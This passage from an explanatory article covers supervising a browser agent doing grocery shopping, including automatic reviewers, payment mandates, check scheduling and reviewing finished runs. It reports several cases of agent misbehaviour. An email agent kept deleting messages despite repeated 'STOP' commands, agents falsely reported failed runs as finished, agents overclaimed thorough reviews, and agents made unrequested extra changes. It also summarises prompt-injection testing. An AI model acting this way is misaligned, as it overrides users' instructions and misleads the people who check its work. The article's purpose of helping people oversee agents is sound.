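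The second stage makes the reviewer practical. The quick check alone raised a false alarm for 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for both stages together. If these figures for programming apply to shopping, more than nine in ten 30-step grocery runs would include at least one false alarm with the quick check alone, and about one in nine would with both stages. Most false alarms take none of the user's time because the agent tries another way.

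The automated reviewer did far better than the people in Anthropic's experiment. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had let through. Both missed the remaining 110. Having a tired person check the reviewer's decisions would have added almost nothing. Someone who reads each request carefully might do better, and Anthropic says the reviewer could be a step backwards for them.

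Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found seriously harmful actions that users hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their work may explain part of the gap.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well agents resisted prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the reviewer on. Attempts succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer for its Codex programming agent. OpenAI has updated that reviewer since the test, and both companies have released newer models. The Claude models also resisted nearly every attack without the reviewer, so most of the protection came from the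 models themselves.

Anthropic was testing a product it sells, and nearly all the evidence concerns programming. The Trajectory Labs test included some browser tasks, but not the protections built into the companies' own browser extensions. Claude in Chrome now uses automatic review by default in its newer side panel. On October 22, Anthropic announced the same default for new sessions in most of its apps on individual and team plans. Anthropic still advises people to stay close or approve actions manually when the task involves money, messages sent in their name or important files.

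An automatic reviewer requires almost no attention from the user, although in Chrome it uses more of their subscription's usage limit. Its main limitation for a shopper is that it checks only for danger. Even a perfect reviewer would let the agent add the wrong taco shells, because that isn't dangerous.

### Paying while the buyer is away

When a user lets an agent complete a purchase without them, the shop and the payment company need evidence that the user agreed to it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is a set of technical rules for providing that evidence.

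The protocol stores a buyer's instructions in digital records that Google calls mandates. The buyer signs a mandate with a cryptographic key, a secret code that produces a signature others can check but can't forge. A shop or payment company can then confirm who signed the mandate and whether anyone has changed it since.

If the buyer is present, the agent prepares a cart and the buyer signs for those exact items and price. If the buyer will be away, they sign an intent mandate beforehand that sets conditions such as a price limit and a time. Google gave the example of buying concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. When the agent finds tickets that meet the conditions, it can complete the purchase without asking the buyer again.

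For the grocery order, the conditions might be one named supermarket, pick-up only, a $120 limit, and an order placed by Friday evening. If the agent tried to spend $150, it would break the signed conditions, and the payment company would have grounds to refuse the payment. The mandate would also help settle a later dispute about what the buyer had authorised.

It wouldn't help with the eggs, because four extra cartons could meet all those conditions. The shopper could add the full shopping list, but would then have to decide in advance on brands, sizes and substitutes. Writing precise conditions could easily take longer than checking the finished cart. The shop and the payment company also have to support the protocol.

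ChatGPT's Wallet instead asks the user to approve a purchase. The user doesn't have to predict everything that might be wrong with it, but the purchase has to wait for them, which could mean missing concert tickets that sell out in minutes. Groceries will usually still be there an hour later, so it makes more sense to approve the actual order.

### A complete set of limits for the grocery order

The shopper can combine these limits as follows, with the agent filling the cart and the shopper paying:

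| Limit | Setting for the weekly order | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The saved instruction, with this week's list | The agent misreads or ignores it |
| Stopping point | A full cart, three failed attempts at one item, or 30 minutes, with a timer on the phone | The agent stops early and reports that it has finished |
| Sites | The supermarket's site only | The agent chooses badly within the site or believes misleading text there |
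| Account | A separate browser profile, signed in only to the supermarket | The agent changes something in the supermarket account |
| Password | Filled in without the model seeing it | The agent misuses the account after signing in |
| Spending | No saved card, and a $120 limit in the instruction | The cart costs too much and the shopper doesn't notice |
| Automatic reviewer | Switched on | The reviewer misses a dangerous action or allows a harmless-looking mistake |
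| Approval | Payment only, after the shopper compares the cart with the list | The shopper overlooks a wrong size or quantity |

Some of these settings overlap on purpose. If the agent ignores the instruction to stop before paying, it still can't pay because it has no card. If it tries to open the shopper's email, the site limit should stop it, and the browser profile isn't signed in to email.

This setup might take 8 minutes: 2 to write the instruction, 4 to create the profile and sign in, 1 to approve the site and 1 to remove the saved card. As worked out earlier, each unattended order with one minute at the checkout then takes 9 minutes, which is 6 minutes less than shopping by hand. Two orders therefore save more time than the setup takes.

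For a single order, the full set of limits isn't worth it, because the process would take 17 minutes and shopping by hand takes 15. The shopper could write the scope, handle payment themselves and skip the other limits, for a total of 11 minutes. The agent would still have access to whatever else is open in the browser, so this suits someone who can use a browser that isn't signed in to email or a bank.

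A shopper who later wants the agent to pay as well would need another safeguard in place of the final approval. A card limited to $120 a week would cap the loss, and a free cancellation period would give the shopper time to check the order afterward. If the supermarket doesn't allow cancellations, it is probably still worth taking a minute to approve the order at the checkout.

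## Deciding when the agent should stop and ask

With those limits in place, the grocery shopper only has to approve the payment. That may be too late if the agent misread the instruction and spent 20 minutes filling a cart at the wrong branch. The agent could stop earlier to ask whether its work is right so far, but every stop takes some of the shopper's time.

### How people deal with a failed run

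Zhou and colleagues looked for the best places for an agent to stop. On four of the five tasks in their first study, the eight participants saw the result only at the end, and seven of them disliked this. One said the results were so far from the request that the run had wasted their time, and that an earlier stop would have let them explain the request better.

When a run went wrong, most people went through the same cycle:

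1. Confirm: They compared the final screenshot with what they had expected.
2. Diagnose: If it looked wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. Correct: They told the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: They waited while the agent repeated the step and everything after it.

Of the 40 runs, 35 reached the second stage and 33 reached the third. The most common mistake was a mismatch between what the agent described and what it did. In one travel task, its list of actions recorded a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9.

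Not everyone followed the cycle exactly. In two runs, people downloaded a spreadsheet and fixed small mistakes themselves because that was easier than having the agent try again. In five other runs, people missed a mistake. In two of those five, it was hard to say what counted as a mistake; for example, the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links.

### A formula for placing the checks

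The researchers modeled the cycle to find the fastest schedule of checks. In the model, each step has its own probability of success, and once a step goes wrong, all later steps count as wrong too. If each of eight steps has an 87.5% chance of success, the agent completes the whole task correctly only 34% of the time.

Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The model calls the expected time from there to the end of the task T[i,j]:

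T[i,j] = confirm + P(all right) × best[j] + Σ P(m fails first) × (diagnose + correct + redo + best[m − 1])

The sign Σ means adding up the last part for every step m from i + 1 to j. The terms work as follows:

- "Confirm" is the time the user takes to decide whether the work up to step j is right. It applies at every check.
- P(all right) is the chance that every step since i succeeded, which is their success probabilities multiplied together. The user then continues from step j, and best[j] is the shortest expected time from there.
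- P(m fails first) is the chance that the steps between i and m succeeded and step m failed.
- If that happens, the user diagnoses each step from i + 1 to m and corrects step m. The agent then redoes steps m to j.
- The agent may get the redone steps wrong again. The formula therefore adds best[m − 1], the shortest expected time from the last step known to be right.

The model finds the best schedule by working backwards. There is always a check after the last step, so it starts with the case where only that step is unconfirmed. It then compares having the user check the last two steps separately or together, and selects the faster option. When it reaches the start of the task, it has found the best next check for every point in the task.

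Zhou and colleagues leave correction time out of this calculation. The user has to correct every mistake no matter when they find it, so including that time would add the same amount to every total and wouldn't change which schedule is best.

The model makes four assumptions:

- Each result is clearly right or wrong.
- The user doesn't know the task well, so they have to search for a mistake from the last confirmed step onwards.
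- Mistakes affect later steps.
- Once the user has confirmed a step, everything before it is right.

The last assumption holds only if people reliably spot mistakes when asked to check, and many don't. In this model, a check that misses a mistake is worse than no check, because the user won't look at those steps again.

The model's assumptions fit a holiday booking better than a grocery order. If the agent books the wrong flight date, the hotel and restaurant bookings will also be wrong. If it adds the wrong taco shells to the cart, the shopper can replace them without having the agent redo anything else. Checking the cart once, when it is finished, is therefore more attractive than the model implies.

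### Working through two steps

When the agent should stop and ask depends on how fast it works. Suppose a task has two steps, each with an 80% chance of success. The user takes 5 seconds to confirm each step and 3 seconds to diagnose it, and the agent takes 10 seconds to redo one.

If the user has already confirmed the first step, only the second remains. There is a 20% chance that it is wrong, in which case the user diagnoses it, the agent redoes it, and the user checks again. The expected time, x, therefore appears on both sides of the equation:

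x = 5 + 0.2 × (3 + 10 + x), so x = 9.5 seconds

With a check after each step, the first check leads to the second 80% of the time. Otherwise the user has to go through the first step again:

y = 5 + 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × (3 + 10 + y), so y = 19.0 seconds

With one check at the end, there is a 20% chance that the first step was wrong and the agent has to redo both. There is a 16% chance that only the second was wrong, so the user diagnoses two steps but the agent redoes one:

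z = 5 + 0.2 × (3 + 20 + z) + 0.16 × (6 + 10 + 9.5), so z = 17.1 seconds

One check at the end is faster here. But if the agent takes 30 seconds to redo a step, it is better to catch a mistake early:

| Time to redo a step | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 17.1 seconds | 19.0 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 29.0 seconds |

The two schedules have equal total times when redoing a step takes 17.6 seconds. These totals leave out the agent's first attempt at the two steps, which takes the same time under both.

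### If the user has left

Most of the difference in that example comes from waiting for the agent to redo its work. The model counts that wait as the user's time, which makes sense for someone watching the agent. Someone who has left to answer email loses almost no time while the agent redoes a step, but has to switch tasks for each check.

Zhou and colleagues didn't calculate this case, but their formula applies to it. If the redo time is zero and task switching adds 20 seconds to each 5-second confirmation, one final check takes 39.6 seconds of the user's attention on average, compared with 64.0 seconds for a check after each step.

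The 20 seconds per switch is an assumption. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people need extra effort to switch tasks and time to recover afterwards, but it gives no figure for agents. The exact figure doesn't affect which schedule takes less time here. One final check takes 9.6 seconds, compared with 14.0, if switching takes no time, and 99.6 seconds, compared with 164.0, if each switch takes a minute.

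When the user is away, a single check at the end is better than a check after each step, which requires one more confirmation and saves the user only a few seconds of diagnosis. The agent does have more to redo with a single check. If a step takes 30 seconds, it spends an average of 22.5 seconds redoing work with one check and 15 with two. But those 7.5 seconds hardly matter to someone who is away, and a run that pauses halfway could wait much longer than that for the user to come back.

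The result is similar for a longer run. In a 30-step run with a 90% chance of success per step, adding a check halfway would take 25 seconds and save the absent user about 19 seconds of diagnosis on average. If each step had a 99% chance of success, the saving would fall to about 6 seconds.

Checking with the user makes more sense early, before they leave. Zhou and colleagues suggest that many early mistakes come from badly communicated goals, which the user can correct if the agent shows a plan first.

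### What happened when people tried the checks

In their 48-person experiment, the researchers compared this schedule with a single check at the end. Each person did the shopping, image-editing and cooking tasks twice, once each way. Participants also did one trial without a mistake so that they wouldn't always expect one.

At each check, participants saw the agent's actions as a row of points. They could click a point to see its screenshot, then mark the first wrong step. The mistakes came from real agents. In the shopping task, for instance, the agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item.

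The average time fell from 264.70 seconds with one final check to 228.86 seconds with the model's schedule, a saving of 13.54%. It was largest for shopping (17.44%) and smallest for image editing (7.46%). The position of the mistake mattered more:

| Position of the mistake | Change in total time with checks during the run |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% shorter |
| Middle | About 2% shorter |
| Late | 4.5% longer |

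A late mistake leaves little work to redo, so the earlier checks have mostly wasted the user's time.

Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the checks during the run, while seven preferred one at the end and two had no preference. Each confirmation during the run also took 38% less time than the single final one, because people only had to consider the latest steps. Some participants who discovered a mistake at the end didn't know where to begin looking.

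These results are good evidence about people who stay with the agent but weaker evidence about people who leave, because participants had nothing else to do while a screen showed that the agent was working. It's therefore not surprising that 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow.

Most of the time saved was probably the agent's working time. Diagnosis took about 22 seconds per trial on average, so the reported 17% reduction would save only about four seconds, and people spent more time confirming. Almost all of the 36 seconds saved must therefore have come from redoing less work, and a person who was free to do something else might have gained nothing.

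Participants' opinions also varied with the task. One wanted frequent checks for planning a trip but only a final check for "adding groceries to my cart". Others expected shopping to be easy for the agent and were frustrated when it wasn't. A schedule of checks based on actual error rates can therefore feel excessive to users even when it saves them time.

### More reliable agents need fewer checks

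The experiment assumed a success rate per step of 87.5% for the 8-step shopping task, 91% for the 12-step image-editing task and 93% for the 16-step cooking game. At those rates, an agent would complete each task without a mistake only about a third of the time. That fitted the benchmarks the researchers used, but the best agent now completes about 76% of WebArena tasks, which would mean a success rate of nearly 97% per step on an 8-step task.

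Six of each participant's seven trials also contained a mistake, so the 13.54% saving mainly reflects runs with mistakes. The checks lengthened runs by 4.5% when the mistake came late. If they lengthen runs without mistakes by the same amount, the average saving disappears when only one run in four contains a mistake.

The model schedules fewer checks for a better agent. The researchers show this with a 16-step image-editing task, in which the user takes 10 seconds to confirm and 3 to diagnose, and the agent takes 10 seconds to redo a step. At a success rate of 70% or less, the model puts a check after nearly every step. The number of checks falls quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remains.

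Agents do some steps less reliably than others, though. In another simulation, four steps in the middle of the task had a success rate of only 75%, and the model put more of its checks there. A grocery agent might add ordinary items almost perfectly but often choose the wrong substitute, so it would make sense to check only the substitutes.

Each run can also update the model. An initial estimate of 90% can count as nine successes and one failure, so ten more successes raise it to 19 out of 20, or 95%. A failure lowers the estimate and makes the checks more frequent again. If the supermarket redesigns its site, however, the old successes may make the agent look more reliable than it is.

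### Actions that can't be undone

Even a better agent still needs some checks. The model measures mistakes by the time needed to redo the work, but redoing the work can't restore a deleted file or unsend an email. Zhou and colleagues suggest future research on mandatory checks for such high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

The check has to come just before the action. A report afterwards may help the user limit the damage, but it comes too late to prevent it. In the two-step example, if the second step were a payment, the user should check after the first step even if that took more time on average.

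The method for valuing a watched run also works for a single check. Suppose 1% of orders are wrong and the user would notice half of those. A check that takes 25 seconds, including the time to switch tasks, saves time on average if an uncaught mistake would take more than 83 minutes to fix (25 ÷ 0.005 = 5,000 seconds).

The agent also has to wait for the answer. The programmer Simon Willison shared a case from February 2026 in which a user asked an email agent to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. This had worked well in a practice inbox, but in a larger one the agent started deleting old emails and kept going while the user sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes.

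The agent was running commands instead of using a browser, but the same thing could happen on a website. A typed "stop" may not work if the agent isn't reading new messages, so the software should block irreversible actions until the user approves them.

### Whether to act, ask or hold back

Many questions during a run are about what the user wants, and they can come up even when the agent hasn't made a mistake. For example, the supermarket may be out of the shopper's usual taco shells but stock its own brand. The agent can add the substitute, ask about it or leave it out.

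*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a way for a system to choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. The system estimates the probability that the user wants an action and gives each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1. It then calculates the average value, or expected utility, of each option and picks the option with the highest.

For the taco shells, the values might be:

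| | Shopper wants the substitute | Shopper doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Add it | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Leave it out | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If there is a 60% chance that the shopper wants the substitute, adding it has an expected utility of 0.60, asking has 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78, and leaving it out has 0.50, so the agent should ask. With these values, asking is best whenever the probability is between 25% and about 86%. The agent should leave the item out below that range and add it above.

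Interruptions change these thresholds. If the shopper is concentrating on something else, both values for asking might fall by 0.2. Asking is then best only between 50% and about 57%, so the agent should nearly always decide by itself. Horvitz similarly notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is deeply focused on another task, so the system should be more certain before acting.

If a wrong payment is 100 times as bad as an interruption, the agent should pay without asking only when it is more than 99% sure the payment is correct.

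Reliable probabilities and values are hard to find. In a university lecture on the timing of proactive software, Mutlu simplifies the theory into a rule: act when confidence is high and the downside is small, ask when both are moderate, and wait when confidence is low, the downside is large or the timing is bad. A browser agent can't always wait without holding up the run, but it can often set one item aside and continue with the others.

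Horvitz used the theory in LookOut, an assistant that read email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut initially learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Horvitz also measured how long people spent on a message before they opened the calendar. They spent more time on longer messages, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those.

If the user ignored a question, LookOut apologised and disappeared. If it couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose. A grocery agent could likewise open the page of taco shells and let the shopper choose a brand instead of guessing.

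### Pausing when there is a choice

Before an agent can stop and ask, it has to recognise that it has a choice to make. *Morae* examined this problem in a one-week field study with four blind and low-vision people. The agent they used reported completing 484 tasks but had completed only 189 correctly. In 182 of the others, the user hadn't given enough detail or several options fitted the request.

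One participant asked the agent for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours had the same price, and the agent chose one without mentioning the others. Interviews suggested that in 95% of such cases, people didn't know there had been a choice, so they couldn't have addressed the choice in their instructions. Checking the final price wouldn't have revealed it either.

The researchers built an agent, also named Morae, that asks itself at every step whether details are missing and whether several options fit the request. When it finds a choice, it also checks whether it has enough information to explain the options, and gathers more before pausing if it doesn't. It should therefore sort the drinks by price before asking about flavours, because the shopper can't choose among the cheapest until the agent has found them.

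Morae then creates a small form with the choices and any default settings. If a user asks for the fastest flight but gives no date, the form can include fields for the date, ticket type and class. Filling these in together is easier than dealing with three separate pauses.

In a test on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause, *Morae* compared the agent with OpenAI's Operator:

| | Morae | Operator |
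|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that needed a pause | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success on tasks that didn't | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Success overall | 55.2% | 53.1% |
| Share of its pauses that were correct | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Share of necessary pauses it made | 69.8% | 59.1% |

Morae found more of the real choices than Operator did, but about two in five of its pauses were unnecessary or came too early. It also did worse than Operator when there was nothing to ask. For someone who delegates mostly routine tasks, Morae could have been more annoying and less successful. Both systems are old, so newer models may recognise choices better.

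The extra questions helped the ten blind and low-vision people who tried both agents. With Morae they made an average of 4.03 choices that matched their preferences, compared with 2.98 with Operator, and they completed 5.5 tasks instead of 3.9. But tasks took longer with Morae, at 129 seconds compared with 87. When the times are divided by the number of tasks completed, Morae's is only about 6% longer.

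One participant was comfortable with the agent working alone but thought others might want more pauses. The researchers suggest scoring how much each step needs a pause, then adjusting the threshold to the user and the action. A payment would trigger a pause at a lower score than scrolling would. The grocery shopper might want to choose the wine but not the washing-up liquid.

### Asking without taking over the user's day

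Even a necessary question can come at a bad time. *Calm Agent*, published in November 2026, proposes that a task should keep going while its user is away and be easy to understand when they return. It gives the user three ways to interact:

- Delegate means stating or changing the goal in ordinary language, such as asking for delivery instead of pick-up.
- Adjust means using a control that is already there, such as a pause button or a box for changing a quantity.
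- Check means looking at the current state without giving an instruction. A shopper might see that 18 of 23 items are in the cart and that one needs a decision.

The agent can also ask the user a question, which stays attached to the task so the user can answer it without reading through an old conversation. Jin and colleagues distinguish questions that can wait from urgent ones, which need a stronger signal. They also suggest that grouping questions would reduce interruptions, although it could delay an urgent decision.

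The desktop prototype Orvlet shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen. The label fades after three seconds if nothing needs attention. If the agent has a question, it appears there without moving the cursor out of the user's document, and stays until the user reads or dismisses it.

This would suit someone writing at the same computer, but a shopper who has gone out won't see a label on the screen. *Calm Agent* is a position paper without a user study, so it doesn't show whether people return to their work faster or miss important questions. Its examples, which include background music and share prices, are also simpler than a supermarket order.

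For the grocery order, the ideas could lead to the following rules:

| What the agent needs | When to ask | What to do without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| A choice of substitute | Together with other questions, once the rest of the cart is ready | Leave the item out and list it in the report |
| A new login | Straight away, by phone notification | Save the progress and wait |
| A new pick-up time because the chosen one is full | Straight away if few times remain | Continue filling the cart but don't choose a time |
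| Approval to pay | When the cart is ready | Don't pay |

A question about the taco shells needs specific details, just as a payment request does. The agent could ask, "Your usual brand of taco shells is out of stock. Should I add the shop's own 12-pack for $2.50? If you don't reply, I'll leave them out." The shopper can answer in a few seconds, and the agent can continue without an answer.

### When the messages don't arrive

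Designing an agent to stop and ask is of little use if its request never reaches the user. People can talk to OpenAI's Dots through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, according to a report at their launch, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). Early reviewers had mixed experiences.

In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) described "frequent issues with permissions and dropped messages" during a few days of testing. He didn't say whether the same permission requests kept returning or approvals failed. Both he and the dot also got confused about whether it should work on its own computer, in his browser or in a separate conversation. He found it too buggy to recommend, although he had got into the habit of using it.

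One interruption was clearly useful. While Shipper was rescheduling a flight and could still change his plans, the dot warned him that the new time conflicted with a meeting request he hadn't read.

*OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) describes a better experience with permissions. The dot started with little access and asked for more when a task required it. To Voorhees, these requests "felt natural" rather than annoying. But they came in the first few days, when he was still deciding what the dot should be able to use.

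He also found that all his work with the dot took place in one long conversation, which he couldn't search. A question about taco shells could easily get lost among messages about other projects. A separate list of unanswered questions would make it easier to find.

Both reviews date from the week of the launch, so OpenAI may have fixed some of these faults. But any notification can fail or go unnoticed, and a run that is waiting for an answer looks much like one that is still working. The 30-minute phone timer from the grocery instructions also helps here, because it reminds the shopper to check even if the agent's question never arrived.

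## Reviewing a finished run

When the phone timer goes off, the shopper may find a message from the agent that all 23 items are in the cart. Before paying, they need to know whether the cart holds what they asked for, whether it meets their conditions (the right brands, sizes, branch and price), and whether the agent changed anything else.

Yin and colleagues passed a test run only if the agent made every required change and no others. In one task, the agent had to mark five unread invoice emails as read. It failed if it marked only four, or if it marked all five plus an unrelated message. The researchers checked the website's stored data and ignored what the page or the agent reported. On the sites they had disturbed, about 18% of the six browser agents' classified failures were runs in which the agent had made every required change. In most of these, it had also altered something it should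 have left alone.

Extra changes are easy to overlook because the requested result is there too. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes a test task in which the correct solution sends three requests to other people. The researchers sent the last request twice, and the test's automatic checks still passed the run. Similarly, a shopper who checks the cart for taco shells may not notice that there are two packets.

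A run can also follow the instruction exactly and still disappoint the user. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents on requests from simulated users, found that those users were sometimes dissatisfied even when the agent fully completed the task.

### Why the agent's report isn't enough

If the agent didn't notice a mistake while working, its final report probably won't mention it either. Yin and colleagues tested agents on sites they had deliberately disturbed, and between 54% and 85% of the runs that agents declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to a shop. The site sent back a false confirmation, and the agent finished after five steps without opening the order to check its status. False reports should be less common on ordinary websites.

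A more capable agent isn't necessarily more likely to report that it failed. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on the same 361 tasks. The stronger one completed 290 and the weaker one 113. When they claimed to have finished, the stronger agent was correct 80.7% of the time and the weaker one 44.9%. But the weaker agent reported failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did.

Reports can also exaggerate how thorough the work was. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models review sets of files and compared each final report with a record of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of runs, there were some files from which the agent hadn't read a single distinctive line. Of the reports on those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that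 falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Those were coding agents reading documents and software, but a shopper has the same problem when a browser agent reports, "I compared all the sizes with your list." The finished cart doesn't show whether it did. A detailed list of actions doesn't prove it either, since Zhou and colleagues found lists that didn't match the agent's own screenshots.

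### Reviewing a run in Magentic-UI

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, published in February 2026 by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington, reports three studies of how people review a browser agent's work. The studies were built on Magentic-UI, which shows the reviewer a lot of information.

The left side of the Magentic-UI screen lists the user's sessions and marks any that need an answer. The trace is in the middle and the agent's browser is on the right. According to *Magentic-UI*, the user edits or accepts a plan before the agent starts, and a progress bar then shows how much of the plan is complete. An icon beside an action in the trace opens the matching screenshot. The run ends with a final answer, and the user can ask further questions about it.

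In the first study, twelve people used this interface to run three tasks at once. They could change the plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results reflect the combined work of person and agent:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a spreadsheet | 10 | 5 |
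| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The one failed pizza order is a useful warning for grocery shoppers. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The trace recorded three items going into the cart, and the participant believed the trace, but the cart held only two.

In the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. In the aquarium task, it couldn't find the youth price for six participants and estimated it instead. Three of those six noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer.

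The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents have their own prices. Only two people noticed. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

An agent that stopped to ask about every assumption like this would be tiresome, but a wrong assumption can change the answer. The assumptions are also hard to predict. On a children's museum's site, which showed all the prices on one page, the same agent assumed that the family *did* live in Washington. The aquarium's site showed the resident price only after a box was ticked.

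### Three shorter displays

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays of a finished run:

- Flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- Citation explains the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that open the relevant screenshots.
- Specification lists the requirements the answer has to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent met, and then the assumptions the agent made. One assumption about a museum membership was that the family wouldn't bring guests.

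Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged answers that Magentic-UI had already produced. With each display, they saw two wrong answers and one right one.

| | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

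The times are long partly because people were thinking aloud and writing down their reasons. Each display also came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

Flowchart probably did worst because it showed the part of a run that usually looks fine. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A diagram can look convincing because the agent went to the right website and ran a sensible search, even if it then read the wrong price. People went back to the full trace more often with Specification (eight times, compared with four for Flowchart and two for Citation), which may explain both the extra time and the better results.

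### Faster review, the same mistakes

For the last study, the researchers combined Specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption led to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used this interface for four and a copy of the original Magentic-UI trace for the other four.

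The researchers reported the results as effect sizes, using Hedges' g. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical result is from the average) and corrects for small samples. The researchers counted 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

For example, people who caught a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the original interface and 230 with the new one. The 41-second difference is about two thirds of the standard deviation of 62 seconds. After the correction, g is -0.65, which is negative because the new interface took less time.

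| | Original | New | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | -0.65 | -1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | -0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

A confidence interval gives a range of effects that fit the data. The intervals for time and accuracy include zero, so the new interface may have made no difference to either. The interval for misplaced confidence only just excludes zero.

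The gain in accuracy is even less impressive than it looks. Based on the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new interface scored higher only because nobody using it rejected a right answer, while people using the original rejected two.

The green ticks may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers added them by hand from the agent's trace, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. As in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, people also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed the mistake elsewhere.

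### HANSEL and interactive evidence

Much of a trace has little to do with the answer. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, went through 96 recorded runs and marked the steps a reviewer would need to check how the agent reached its answer. On average, 3.09 of 12.26 steps were needed. The others included loading home pages, scrolling, and searches the agent later abandoned.

The researchers built a system, also called HANSEL, to find the important pages automatically:

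1. It converts the record of a run into a standard list of steps. Each step has the agent's observation, its reasoning, its action and the address of the page.
2. It groups consecutive steps at the same address into one page visit.
3. A language model reads the request, the final answer and the list of visits. It picks out the pages behind the answer and copies the exact words or settings that matter, such as a search for "Detroit, MI".
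4. HANSEL opens live versions of those pages and repeats the agent's searches, filters and scrolling, so that each page looks as it did to the agent. It highlights the important parts in red.

An ordinary source link often loses the agent's searches and filters. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park. A HANSEL user could see the wrong location and correct it on the same page, keeping the student filter and the sorting by price.

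HANSEL's selection is good but incomplete. The researchers had marked 80.2% of the 227 pages it picked as necessary (its precision), and it found 86.3% of the 211 necessary pages (its recall). It missed about 29 necessary pages and included about 45 unnecessary ones.

Fourteen people then worked through eight tasks, using HANSEL for four and a chat-style interface with the answer and source links for the other four. Both interfaces included the full trace. The agent had answered half of the tasks incorrectly, and participants had to submit the right answer within five minutes.

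| | HANSEL | Source links |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer submitted | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Right answer submitted when the agent's was wrong | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Average time when the submitted answer was right | 130 seconds | 168 seconds |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.82 |

The overall difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. Even with HANSEL, people failed to correct about a third of the agent's wrong answers.

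The time comparison covers only the 88 attempts that ended with a right answer, which makes sense because quickly accepting a wrong answer shouldn't count as saving time. But leaving out the other 24 attempts means the two averages cover slightly different mixes of people and tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with all 112 attempts. After allowing for differences between people and tasks, they estimated that HANSEL saved about 45 seconds, compared with 43 for the successful attempts alone, so the restriction doesn't seem to explain the result.

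People probably saved time because they had less of the task to repeat. In half of the successful attempts with HANSEL, they never opened a separate browser, compared with only two of 42 with source links. Some participants, however, checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were right. Participants also knew that a researcher was observing them and wanted correct answers, so they may have checked more carefully than they would at home.

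HANSEL leaves out abandoned searches, so a reviewer could miss a better option that appeared in one. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a run in which the agent gave a plausible answer, but a map shown 18 steps before the end included a closer park than the one the agent had chosen. A reviewer who never saw that map would have no reason to doubt the answer.

A lack of evidence can also be revealing. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent asked for the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum had answered from general knowledge. HANSEL would have no pages to show for that answer, which should make a reviewer suspicious.

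The researchers tested HANSEL on finding information. A shopping version would need extra care, because repeating every click on a supermarket page could add a second packet of taco shells to the cart.

### What each format can hide

Neither research team timed all the common formats on the same tasks, so the speeds in this table are partly a matter of judgment:

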